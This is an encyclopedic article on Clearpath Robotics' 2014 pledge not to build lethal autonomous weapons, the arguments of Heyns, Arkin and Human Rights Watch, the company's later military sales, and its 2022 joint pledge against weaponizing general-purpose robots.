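# Clearpath Robotics' 2014 pledge not to build lethal autonomous weapons

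## How a supplier of military robots came to make the pledge

On 13 August 2014 Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles with military customers, pledged not to build weapons that kill without a human decision. Its co-founder and chief technical officer, Ryan Gariepy, gave the reasons in an open letter and called for an international ban on such weapons. He also declared support for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that had been pressing governments for a ban since 2013.

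### The company in 2014

Clearpath grew out of a student robotics team. Matt Rendall, Ryan Gariepy, Pat Martinson and Bryan Webb, friends who studied mechatronics engineering at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, turned their final-year project into the idea for a company, according to the University of Waterloo's *Clearpath Robotics* (2022). They founded it in 2009. The founders began with a robot to clear minefields, Robohub reported in *Clearpath's public stance on Killer Robots sets precedence in corporate responsibility* (2014). The company's name comes from that goal, according to The New Atlantis (2015).

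Five years later Clearpath had 56 employees. One of its products was the Husky A200, an all-terrain, general-purpose robot. Buyers fit this kind of mobile base with cameras, laser scanners or arms to suit the task. Clearpath's clients included Canada's Department of National Defence, the US Department of Defense, the Canadian Space Agency, Google and MIT, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots*. Much of the American military work was research. In *Getting to Know Ryan Gariepy*, a 2015 interview for the magazine Arms Control Today, Gariepy told Morley that Clearpath worked with the research arms of the US Navy, Army and Air Force.

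A supplier of military robots has a stake in the argument over autonomous weapons even if it never designs a weapon. The same robotic base can carry a tool for defusing roadside bombs or a gun, and much of the software that steers it over rough ground is the same in either case.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Christof Heyns (2013), the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, used the term "lethal autonomous robotics" in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* for robotic weapons that, once someone has activated them, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Both the US Department of Defense and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch accepted this definition at the time. Governments and Clearpath settled on the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which Gariepy's letter applied to systems that can do something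 potentially lethal without a person having made the "final decision".

Heyns used "autonomous" to describe machines that work in open, changing surroundings, so their actions may be hard to foresee. The term in this sense has nothing to do with free will. He contrasted it with "automatic", which describes machines such as household appliances that work in surroundings their makers can predict.

Human control over such a machine comes in degrees. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each use of force. Taranis, a British prototype combat drone, could find an enemy by itself but could attack only with authorisation from its mission command. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts unless a supervisor cancels the action. Heyns doubted that this safeguard would be of much use in practice, because robots often reach decisions in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no access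 to the information behind them. A supervisor who cannot react in time is, in effect, out of the loop. In the remaining case, people set the goals and switch the weapon on, but nobody can veto what it does after that.

Weapons with much of this autonomy already existed. Israel's Harpy is a "fire-and-forget" system that, once launched, detects, attacks and destroys radar transmitters. Samsung Techwin had supplied guard robots for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. These had human operators but also an automatic mode, so the degree of human control could depend on a setting.

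Heyns wrote in 2013 that no one had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy. That may no longer be true. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross warned that such weapons were under development, but they had not confirmed their use on a battlefield (Associated Press, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, 2026). *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), which draws on the New York Times, describes a Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July. Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage and no link to an operator. People had sent the drone to a gas station, where its software picked out propane tanks, but it missed them and hit a wall. Whether a human made the "final decision" depends on whether that means the decision to attack the station or the choice of what to hit there.

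### The debate Clearpath was following

When asked how the company had come to the issue, Gariepy gave Morley a short reading list that included *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and *Wired for War* by Peter W. Singer, both from 2009. Arkin, who did not oppose the technology, had proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep their actions within the law of war.

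The third item on the list was *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page Human Rights Watch report. It was issued on 19 November 2012, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Losing Humanity report*, though Gariepy dated it to 2013. Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities that hold soldiers back from killing civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter. It asked governments to ban the weapons before anyone fielded them.

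Two days after that report came out, the US Department of Defense, which Clearpath would count among its clients, issued a directive on autonomous weapons. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force", and it barred the development and fielding of fully autonomous weapons unless officials had followed set procedures. Heyns welcomed this as a form of moratorium, though it was well short of a ban because the same officials could approve the weapons.

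Members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed the coalition in October 2012, according to the campaign's *Campaign Outreach at the United Nations in New York* (2014). They launched it publicly in London on 23 April 2013 under a steering committee of nine organisations, according to the campaign's *Consensus*. Human Rights Watch coordinated the work, and Mines Action Canada was a co-founder. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* gives the coalition's aim as a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of killer robots.

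Heyns's report, dated 9 April 2013, mattered most to Clearpath. Gariepy told Robohub that the company had followed the subject closely since the report was published. Heyns took the case for autonomous weapons seriously. He wrote that robots would not act out of revenge, panic or fear, and that a robot that could not determine whether a stranger was a fighter could move closer and hold its fire until shot at, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. Robots could also keep a digital record of their actions, which might make abuses easier to investigate.

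Heyns weighed this against the demands of the law of war. An attacker has to tell fighters from civilians, which includes recognising someone who is wounded or trying to surrender. The attack must also be proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive relative to the military advantage sought. Lawyers interpret that rule using ideas such as common sense, good faith and the judgement of a reasonable commander, and he thought it an open question whether programmers could ever put these into code. A robot cannot be held responsible for a wrongful death, and it was unclear who should be instead. He also worried that governments would go to war more readily if they did not have to risk their own soldiers.

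He thought a machine that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but one that had to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. He therefore asked states for national moratoria on the testing, production, transfer and use of such weapons until they had agreed on an international framework. In a single sentence, he also asked robot developers for codes of conduct. Clearpath would go further by promising not to build lethal autonomous weapons and calling for a ban on them instead of a moratorium.

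States first discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented his findings to the UN Human Rights Council, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. That November, the 117 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to hold a meeting of experts. Representatives from 87 countries attended the meeting in Geneva in May 2014, according to Docherty (2014) in *Taking on 'Killer Robots'*. The states were to decide at their annual meeting in November 2014 whether to continue the talks. Clearpath's letter appeared about midway between the May and November meetings.

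The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group critical of military robotics, drafted a call for a ban in 2010, but only a handful of academics and others supported it. According to ICRAC, nearly 300 roboticists and computer professionals signed its new call in 2013. They all signed as individuals. Robohub reported that the Campaign had no backing from the for-profit robotics sector until August 2014.

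Clearpath also had no national policy to follow. The Campaign's Canadian members had held public events in Ottawa on 28 and 29 April 2014, ahead of the Geneva talks (University of Ottawa, 2014). In August, Paul Hannon, executive director of Mines Action Canada, told Robohub that the foreign affairs and defence departments were still discussing the matter and had not declared a position.

### From the staff debate to the letter

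Nearly everything public about how Clearpath made the decision comes from an interview Gariepy gave Robohub in the week after the announcement. Shortly before Christmas 2013, the company's employees spent a Friday afternoon debating lethal autonomous weapons. Clearpath then polled the staff to find out whether they agreed, and began drafting a public statement, which Gariepy wrote. The company published it nearly eight months after the debate.

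Robohub presented the decision as based on the wishes of the 56 employees. The evidence for that is thin. Clearpath has not published the poll's question, turnout or result, and 56 is the size of the staff in August 2014, not on the day of the debate. Gariepy's letter mentions long arguments over the pros and cons, followed by a judgement that "we, as a whole" had reached. That wording fits a unanimous vote and a clear majority with some dissenters equally well. It is also unclear whether the staff voted on the ethics of the weapons or on a public pledge with its commercial consequences.

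Gariepy gave several reasons for speaking out when the company could simply have declined such work. In October 2014 he told a meeting held alongside the UN General Assembly that "upon discussion" the company had seen a real threat emerging and had judged it worth his time to speak about it, according to Clearpath Robotics (2014). The next year he told Morley that private industry was quickly coming to dominate robotics research, while people still approached the issue as if governments had the most say over it. The technology might therefore arrive before the international community could act. At a later talk in Waterloo, which Communitech reported, he said the company did not want to open a newspaper one day and find its own black and yellow robots armed and on a battlefield.

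Gariepy told Robohub that the managers had also considered the risks to the business, accepted that there were some, and went ahead because the statement matched what the team and its partners believed. He gave no figure for the revenue at stake. In 2015 he still thought the company might lose some of its military contracts at some point.

Within days of the announcement, outsiders made differing guesses about how much the pledge would hurt the firm. Robohub's writer thought Clearpath was young and nimble enough to avoid lasting harm, since it had no public shareholders and was small beside Samsung, which made sentry robots, or iRobot, which made battlefield robots and vacuum cleaners. Hannon thought the pledge might put off foreign partners, whom a Canadian company needed because much of the field's research money came from outside Canada, above all from the United States.

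Clearpath planned the release to attract attention. It gave the story as an exclusive to the news site Business Insider and reprinted the full letter in a press release on its own website, according to HuffPost's *Ethical Robot Companies*. Hennessey (2014) posted the press release on 13 August under a headline calling Clearpath the world's first robotics company to pledge not to make "killer robots". Two days later, in *Here's the World's First Robotics Company* (2014), Hennessey pointed readers to the Business Insider article and quoted its line "We're choosing to value our ethics over potential future revenue." The Campaign published the full letter on its site, and Gariepy said on CBC Radio that he hoped other companies in Canada and abroad would follow.

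## What the pledge says and how it argues

### A promise, a ban and an appeal

In its announcement, Clearpath made a promise about its own products, supported an international ban, and urged others to act. The promise comes from the press release, not Gariepy's open letter. In the release, the company "vouched to not manufacture weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop" while continuing to work with military clients. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quoted those words above its posted copy of the letter. BrainStation's *Canadian Robotics Manufacturer Pledges Not to Make 'Killer Robots'* (2014) quoted them on the day of the announcement.

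In the letter itself, Gariepy called the development of lethal autonomous weapons "unwise, unethical" and asked for an international ban. He urged anyone with influence over public policy to stop it, asked people who saw a business opportunity in the technology to use their skills elsewhere, and told the public to speak up. He said only that Clearpath itself would keep supplying armed forces with autonomous systems, above all for work with civilian uses such as logistics and search and rescue.

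He also insisted on "the strictest regulation of this technology". Regulation, unlike a ban, lets somebody own the weapon on certain conditions. He may have considered a ban the strictest form of regulation, since he acknowledged that he was asking for "entire avenues of research" to be closed off. But the US directive of 2012 had regulated autonomous weapons without banning them, so an official content with that directive could have agreed with half of the letter.

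Later versions of the promise were broader. A week after the announcement, Gariepy's summary of the letter for Robohub still concerned building: "not only do we not build them, we don't believe anybody should build them." According to Clearpath Robotics, he said at the UN in October 2014 that the company would not pursue the development of such weapons "at all", or take up opportunities from others that might encourage it. In 2015 Morley described a company policy of not accepting any work related to building robotics for lethal autonomous systems.

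A firm that has promised only not to manufacture a weapon could still write its targeting software or advise the company that builds it, but refusing all related work would rule out both. The October statement is the better evidence that Clearpath meant more than it had promised in the press release, because it is in Gariepy's own words, while Morley's version is a journalist's summary.

### Which machines the definition covers

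Gariepy defined the weapons covered by the pledge as machines that take potentially lethal action without a human making the final decision. He said explicitly that he did not mean every military machine, or every machine that acts without human direction.

The pledge rules out a turret that selects a target and shoots by itself. It does not cover a mine-clearing robot, even one that nobody steers, because the robot's job is to remove explosives, not to attack anyone. It also does not cover a reconnaissance vehicle that finds its own way and reports what it detects, provided that people decide whether to attack. Clearpath never promised to keep weapons off robots altogether, so a gun mounted on a robot is also outside the pledge if a person fires it by remote control.

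If a person in the loop must approve each shot, the turret falls outside the letter's definition, however hurried the approval. The letter doesn't explicitly cover a turret with a supervisor on the loop who can only cancel shots. But someone who merely fails to object has hardly made the final decision, so the letter is most naturally read as condemning this turret too.

Gariepy has since used the terms more loosely. In *Disarmament in Times of War*, an interview with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, he discussed Phalanx, a gun system for close-range defence, and Iron Dome, which intercepts missiles. He described their crews as in the loop because they switch the systems on and off, and as on the loop while they watch, although nobody approves each shot. If switching a weapon on counts as the final decision, the 2014 definition forbids much less than it seems to.

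### Whether a machine could tell whom to shoot

Two of the letter's arguments concern what machines can do. Gariepy wrote that the technology could "kill indiscriminately", and that computers would not be able "in the foreseeable future" to make the subjective decisions needed to check that a target is legitimate and to keep force proportionate. He offered no technical evidence for either claim in the letter, but supplied some on 14 April 2015 at a side event in Geneva that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) organised during the second UN meeting of experts.

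According to The New Atlantis (2015), Gariepy described a general trade-off in robotics between capability and predictability. Engineers can test most of what a robot will do if it follows a few fixed rules, but such a robot cannot do much. A robot that learns from examples can handle situations its makers never listed, so they cannot be sure what it will do in them. Gariepy worried that military needs would push designers towards capability. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* treats predictability as a matter of degree and considers a weapon predictable if it behaves as expected within the limits of the task it was designed for. An enemy has a strong incentive to push the weapon outside those limits.

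Gariepy's example was image recognition. A day earlier, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had told the delegates that neural networks were now better than humans at some image classification tasks. Gariepy replied that the same kind of network made bizarre errors. It could mistake a uniform pattern for a familiar object, or recognise a picture correctly and then fail on the same picture after someone had added noise too faint for a human to notice. An attacker designs this noise to mislead the network, so a high average score on test pictures gives little assurance about how a weapon would perform against people who are trying to fool it.

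Networks also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. According to Communitech, Gariepy said in a Waterloo talk sometime between mid-2018 and mid-2019 that a network at Clearpath's sister company Otto sometimes identified other Otto robots as household furniture.

He has kept to this argument as AI has improved. In the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung interview, he described "jailbreaks", which trick large language models into ignoring their restrictions, as a more complex form of the problem he had raised in Geneva. In Scott's *Q&A*, an interview that the Canadian technology site BetaKit published in April 2026, he asked whether anyone would want a tool that miscites articles to decide on lethal force. A chatbot's citation errors are weak evidence about a system built and tested only for targeting. They better support his narrower view that armed forces should not use large language models to choose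 targets.

Better recognition would weaken the argument about legitimate targets. At the Geneva meeting, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned against judging future capabilities by today's technology, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015). Better recognition would not resolve the problem of proportionality, because a machine that identified every person correctly would still have to weigh their deaths against a military gain, and there is no agreed scale for that. A future system might imitate the judgements of experienced officers very closely, but whether that is enough is a moral and legal question that accuracy tests cannot settle.

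### Arkin's opposing case

Gariepy conceded that a computer might be less likely than a person to make rash decisions under fire. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whose book was on Gariepy's reading list, had built his argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) on that possibility. He compared robots with soldiers as they actually behave, citing a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, which included needless damage to property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

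Like Heyns, Arkin thought that a robot could hold its fire when unsure of a target and would not act out of fear or anger. He also thought it need not share the human habit of fitting new information to expectations, which may have contributed to the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot could combine information from more sensors than a person could, and do it faster. It could also report crimes by the soldiers it served with, who might behave better if they knew this.

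Arkin reached the conclusion most directly opposed to Clearpath's in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He argued that there might be a moral duty to use robots if they could spare more civilians than soldiers do, and that it was premature to ban them before research had shown whether they could. Gariepy had written that he saw "no compelling justification" for the technology, but saving civilians would be one. Israel argued similarly in Geneva in 2015, telling the other states that prudent use of such weapons might even promote compliance with the law.

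Arkin acknowledged that this was far off. He had tested his prototype only in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily", at first in narrow situations. The "daunting problems" he listed included telling fighters from civilians and putting the law into a form a machine could reason with. He supported Heyns's call for a moratorium. He and Gariepy therefore agreed that the machines of the time were not fit for use, but they disagreed about whether to rule out later ones. The survey figures do not settle that disagreement, because they show how badly some soldiers behave but do not measure how well a robot would.

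In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepted part of Arkin's case, granting that confining the weapons to restricted areas could make it much easier to tell legitimate targets from others. But he objected that "better than soldiers" is a sufficient standard only for someone who judges actions essentially by their results, which is a disputed position in ethics. He thought the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves was weaker than some critics have claimed, but strong enough to justify a prohibition.

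Another reply to Arkin in the letter is that a robot would lack the "morality, sense, or emotional understanding" to resist a wrong or inhumane order. Some soldiers do resist such orders, though the survey suggests that they can't be relied on to do so. A machine could refuse too. Arkin had such machines in mind, since he listed the military's possible reluctance to let robots refuse orders among the objections to his own proposal.

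The argument is more convincing if it is about who controls the software. A government that wants its troops to massacre civilians needs many people to go along with it, but with robots it needs only the few who can switch off the safeguards. Progress in AI could make a robot better at judging orders, but that would not protect against someone who can reprogram it.

### Arguments that better machines would not answer

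Gariepy said at the UN in October 2014 that his main point had been that a technology can become possible without it being right to use. Several of the letter's arguments would still apply if the machines worked well.

One argument is that the weapons could "proliferate rapidly". Robohub's *This military robotics company vows to never make a killer robot* (2014) reports that when Fast Company asked him that autumn how far off they were, he answered, "We can do it right now, with parts I bought off the Internet." This fit his view that the technology was nowhere near safe, since an unsafe weapon is easier to build. Some UN delegates were concerned to hear that armed groups outside any government could afford one. In Geneva he again stressed how little the components cost.

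As AI becomes better and cheaper, this argument gets stronger, but a ban also becomes harder to enforce. Arkin noted that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139, and doubted that a ban on autonomous weapons would work any better. A treaty would constrain armies and their large suppliers more than it would a small group with a workshop.

Gariepy also believed that the technology would lead its owners to value human life less. He gave no evidence for this. The claim could mean that killing at a distance dulls the conscience of the person who does it. Arkin cited research on this, but his example was crews in Nevada who controlled aircraft over Afghanistan and Iraq, where a human still released the bombs. This objection applies just as much to the remotely fired gun that Clearpath's definition allows.

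The other possible meaning is Heyns's worry that governments will fight more readily if they risk no soldiers of their own. Gariepy suggested in Waterloo that they might also fight for longer, asking whether the Vietnam War would have ended as soon as it did "if American soldiers were not dying every day". Remotely controlled weapons also have some of this effect, but they still need an operator for each attack. More capable autonomous weapons would replace more soldiers and make the problem worse.

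In the same talk he described a danger missing from the letter. If two hostile countries both placed autonomous weapons along a border, a single fault could set off a "flash war" that escalated before people could step in. He compared this with the sudden stock market crashes that trading software causes, where the exchange can at least reverse the trades. Accurate targeting would not remove this risk, because it comes from how fast the two sides' machines react to each other.

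The letter also states that killer robots are not "a necessary step on the road to self-driving cars", robot caregivers or safer factories. This answers the fear that a ban would hold back civilian robotics, but is not in itself a reason to oppose the weapons. Gariepy acknowledged in Waterloo that military research had given civilians satellite navigation and the internet, but he said that a device for deciding whether to kill someone was "really only good for killing". The New Atlantis pointed out that technology now flows mostly from civilian to military use. That supports his claim that civilian robotics can do without the weapons, but it also means that civilian progress will keep supplying most of the weapons' parts, regardless of pledges like Clearpath's.

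Finally, Gariepy warned that the robotics revolution was "not going to wait" for the debate. This is a reason to act soon, and it supports Heyns's moratorium and a ban equally. Events at first supported his warning: in August 2017, three years after his letter, he complained that UN discussions were still being delayed (Clearpath Robotics, 2017). But in the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung interview he said that governments had regulated AI very quickly once large language models appeared, which proved to him that they could do this when they believed in a risk.

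### Who answers for an unlawful killing

The letter does not address who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon killed someone unlawfully. The omission is surprising, because Heyns and Human Rights Watch had both raised the question in reports that Clearpath knew. Human Rights Watch later devoted a report to it, *Mind the Gap* (April 2015), which discusses whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the robot would end up in court.

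Each answer has objections. Punishing a robot achieves nothing. It seems unfair to blame commanders for errors they could not have foreseen, or engineers for a system they handed over decades earlier, and states seldom volunteer to take legal responsibility, as The Jerusalem Post explained. The blame may then fall on the last person in the chain, deservedly or not. According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about autonomous machines in general, and Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007.

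Criminal law can widen the gap because the International Criminal Court interprets its requirement of intent strictly. Foreseeing a harmful outcome and accepting the risk is not enough for a conviction, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). A commander who knew a robot might kill civilians and used it anyway could escape conviction there. Some lawyers want to adapt the doctrine of indirect perpetration, which covers people who commit a crime through someone else. Arkin thought the law should treat a robot like any other weapon and hold the humans behind it responsible, from scientists to soldiers. But he had earlier listed finding a clear way to assign that responsibility as an unsolved problem.

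In Waterloo, Gariepy raised "the chain of responsibility" as one of several questions. By the time of his Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung interview, it had become his main objection. The interview is undated, but it carries a disclaimer on behalf of Rockwell Automation, which bought Clearpath in 2023, so he gave it around the time of the sale or later. He said that machines already made life-and-death decisions in places without civilians. Where civilians were present, he found such decisions morally objectionable "if there is no chain of responsibility". He was less concerned about the machines themselves than about people blaming the code and leaving nobody at fault.

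He repeated this to Scott in April 2026. He said accountability had to lie with a human, specifically with the military, which has the most experience in using force appropriately. He did not want officers to shift it to "some engineer who wrote some code 10 years ago". Gariepy had an interest in that answer as an engineer who had sold robots to armed forces, though it is also the traditional one. He supported weaponised robots "to some degree", with reasonable controls and certification. Scott had quoted the letter's call for a ban and asked where he stood now. Gariepy neither repeated nor withdrew the call in the published answer.

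Accountability is a different test from the one in the letter. A legislature could hold commanders responsible for everything a weapon does after they launch it, even if no human decides on the individual shots. Such a law would ensure that someone was responsible but still permit weapons that the 2014 definition rules out. It would be fair only if commanders could foresee roughly what the weapon would do. More accurate machines would cause fewer unlawful deaths, but if they were also harder to predict, it would be harder to blame anyone fairly for the deaths that still occurred.

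Gariepy does not think a nominal supervisor solves the problem. He told the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung about a self-driving car whose safety driver had to watch the road for hours in case the software failed. The driver was not paying attention at the critical moment, and the car killed someone crossing the road. He concluded that human control is meaningful only if it allows for people's reaction times and attention spans. He would also have people decide in advance where a weapon may operate, for how long and with how much force.

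## How the pledge applied to Clearpath's own business

### Military sales after the pledge

Clearpath kept selling robots to armed forces after August 2014, as Gariepy had announced in the open letter. He introduced logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue with the word "especially", so they were examples rather than the only permitted uses. Reconnaissance is the closest of the three to combat, since troops may shell an enemy position because of information a robot collected.

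The company's next product came out of work for the US Army. On 15 September 2014, a month after the pledge, Robohub (2014) published Clearpath's announcement of the Jackal, a small weatherproof vehicle for outdoor research. The Army Research Laboratory had contracted Clearpath earlier that year to design it, and gave feedback during development. *ARL Husky Chooses Its Own Path with Terrain Classification* (Gould, 2015), a post on the company's blog, described the laboratory's field tests of vision-based autonomy on two Huskies. In August 2017, Clearpath Robotics announced in a press release that Gariepy had signed another letter in favour of a ban. The same press release listed the military among the company's markets.

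The pledge ruled out building lethal autonomous weapons but did not restrict who Clearpath could sell to, so none of these sales broke it. It was harder to apply to much of what the company sold, which was not a weapon but could still be connected with one.

### Three hard cases in Geneva

After Gariepy's talk in Geneva in April 2015, a writer for The New Atlantis asked him over beers whether Clearpath would work on a client's autonomous tank if the job covered only the navigation, so that the tank did not run anybody over, and not the fire controls. Gariepy said he would refuse, because the client had "just admitted it's a lethal autonomous weapon".

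That fits the broader policy of refusing all related work, which goes further than the promise in the press release. But applying the policy also depends on what the client discloses. An army could ask for software to steer a heavy vehicle over rough ground without mentioning that the vehicle would carry a gun.

The writer then asked about a drone that patrols an estate with a taser, and about a missile fitted with an algorithm on which Clearpath held the patent. If the algorithm detected a person, it would divert the missile. It would not guide the missile to its target, so it could only save lives. Gariepy threw up his hands and said he had a business to run.

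The taser case depends on the words "potentially lethal" in the letter's definition. Tasers sometimes kill, so a drone that fires one without human approval plausibly falls under the pledge, whatever the manufacturer calls it. The missile case is harder. If the missile chooses its own targets, Gariepy's answer about the tank implies that Clearpath should refuse to license the algorithm, even though more people might die as a result. If a person chooses the target, the missile is not a lethal autonomous weapon under the letter's definition, so the pledge does not apply.

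Gariepy did not want to settle such cases in advance. He considered the freedom to decide each one as it arose, and to change his mind, an advantage of running a private company. He wanted a law so that he would not have to think about the details himself, and he told the people debating a ban to work them out and "tell me what to do".

This was a reasonable division of labour for the co-founder of a company with about 80 employees. But it meant customers and staff could not predict which contracts he would turn down, and an assurance that depends on one person's judgement is less reliable once that person no longer controls the company.

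### What enforces the promise

Clearpath's standard sales contract, *Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), does not mention weapons. It requires customers to obey the law, operate the equipment safely and follow Canadian and American export rules. The closest it comes to restricting the arming of a robot is a warning that adding components may make the robot less safe. The contract also replaces all earlier communications between the parties about the equipment, so a buyer takes on no obligation from the 2014 letter. If a customer who has paid in full resells the robot without Clearpath's consent, the only stated consequence, apart from the export rules, is the loss of the warranty.

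Clearpath's terms do let it refuse to supply certain customers, demand full details of the end use and final destination, and cancel a sale if the customer's statement of end use is unsatisfactory. These powers mostly appear in a clause on export controls, but Clearpath could also use them to screen out weapons projects. It has not published how often it uses them or whether it has ever refused a sale because of the pledge. The terms date from October 2020, so Clearpath may have changed them since, and individual military contracts may contain other conditions.

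Clearpath has written ethical conditions on other subjects into its contracts. Its *Terms and Conditions of Purchase* (2023) require suppliers to guarantee that they prohibit child labour and human trafficking, and to follow international rules against corruption. These terms don't mention weapons either, although a parts supplier is not the most likely party to arm a robot.

Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the four-legged robot Spot, has gone further. Its terms of sale prohibit customers from using its products as weapons, to enable weapons, or to harm or intimidate any person or animal. Such a clause will not stop an army determined to ignore it, but it gives the seller grounds to act against a customer who breaks it.

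*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector*, published by the Dutch peace organisation PAX in 2019, recommends that technology companies commit publicly to not contributing to lethal autonomous weapons and adopt a clear policy to that effect. It also recommends that an ethics committee assess each project and that companies examine the possible uses of everything they develop. Contracts should forbid the use of the technology in such weapons, and employees should know what they are working on and be free to discuss their concerns.

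Clearpath had made its public commitment five years earlier. It had also held an open discussion, the staff debate of December 2013, though it is unclear whether later employees had the same opportunity. It appears to have done little on the remaining points. Gariepy told Morley that the company considered both the negative and positive impact of its systems, but Clearpath does not appear to have published a review procedure, named an ethics committee or commissioned an audit. Its standard sales terms also lack the clause.

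The measures were practicable. Google told PAX that it had a formal review structure and had completed more than 100 reviews. VisionLabs, a Russian company, said its contracts prohibited military use of its technology and that it monitored what its partners built with the technology. These are the companies' own survey answers, and they don't prove that the procedures worked. Clearpath may have had similar habits in private, but outsiders have only Gariepy's word for how it applied the pledge.

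### The 2022 letter on general-purpose robots

On 6 October 2022 Clearpath signed a second promise, this time with five other robot makers: Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Boston Dynamics led the effort, and the text followed a year of discussion among the companies, according to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022).

The signatories' immediate concern was amateurs rather than armies. They complained of "a small number of people" who had publicised makeshift attempts to arm robots that anyone could buy. Military Times reported that a video that July had shown a Unitree robot, reportedly fitted out by a Russian hoverbike manufacturer, firing a weapon.

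The full text is in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. The companies promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that enables them, and not to support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended applications "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk.

The 2022 commitment went much further than Clearpath's 2014 promise, which only required keeping humans in the loop and so allowed a Husky with a remotely fired gun. In 2022 the companies objected to weapons on robots whether or not people steered them. Their objection was not limited to lethal weapons, so it also covers tasers, at least on Clearpath's own robots. The promise not to support others also covers help that stops short of manufacture.

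In other respects the second promise is narrower. It covers general-purpose robots with advanced mobility, a category that the companies did not define. The category presumably isn't limited to legged robots, because Clearpath's own vehicles ran on wheels and the letter would otherwise have covered none of them. But a vehicle designed from the start for an army is hardly general-purpose, and the 2014 promise would cover it if it attacked without a human decision. The companies also wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. They asked policymakers to prohibit misuse of the robots, whereas Gariepy had asked for an international ban on a class of weapon.

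The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noticed these limits at once. According to *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech* (Ventresca, 2022), it pointed out that the pledge did not rule out future collaboration with armed forces. Military Times singled out the phrase "when possible" as inviting scepticism. A manufacturer can learn much more about a laboratory that buys ten robots directly than about someone who buys one second-hand. Clearpath did not withdraw its earlier promise when it signed, so both apply, and each covers some machines that the other does not.

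### The objection over combat vehicles

The most specific accusation against Clearpath came from a user of the Open Robotics forum. Open Robotics maintains the Robot Operating System (ROS), free software that many robot builders share. The user, who had been criticized for putting a toy gel gun on a robot dog, argued in a post titled *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization* that Clearpath had already violated the 2022 pledge. The user wrote that the US Army was using Clearpath's Huskies and larger Warthogs to develop the logic for its Robotic Combat Vehicle. The Army's own software for autonomous vehicles also relied on ROS. The user considered it hypocritical for companies to condemn hobbyists while supplying the military with the parts of a weapon.

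The U.S. Army intends its navigation research for combat vehicles. In the Army's *Army researchers augment combat vehicles with AI* (2020), John Fossaceca, who managed a research programme at the Army Research Laboratory, said the laboratory could pass its autonomy software to the Army's vehicle developers for the next generation of combat vehicles. He wanted the vehicles to be "fully autonomous" so that soldiers would not have to steer them with their heads down. He called the work foundational research and was describing how vehicles find routes and read terrain, not how they choose targets.

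The laboratory has continued to use Clearpath's vehicles. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) used an unarmed Warthog to test a way of planning routes beyond the range of a robot's own sensors. Gregory works at the laboratory, which funded the research jointly with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The team trained a model to estimate which ground a vehicle can cross, using satellite images, laser scans from aircraft and the GPS tracks of human drivers. On seven routes at two sites, the Warthog's paths came within 5.5% of the length of a human driver's, and operators had to intervene about 85% less often than when the robot planned only from its immediate surroundings.

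These sources support a link between Clearpath's vehicles and research that the Army hopes to use in combat vehicles. They do not show that Clearpath worked on the Robotic Combat Vehicle itself, or that software tested on a Husky or Warthog ended up in one. Part of the post's evidence is also weaker than it looks. The post quotes an Army passage about fitting the software to Boston Dynamics robots as a basis for "Combat Vehicle Robotics". A nearly identical passage in DVIDS's *Army demos advancements in robotics operations in subterranean environments* names no manufacturer and says that part of the work aimed to use small ground vehicles "as Deployable Sensors", a phrase missing from the post's quotation.

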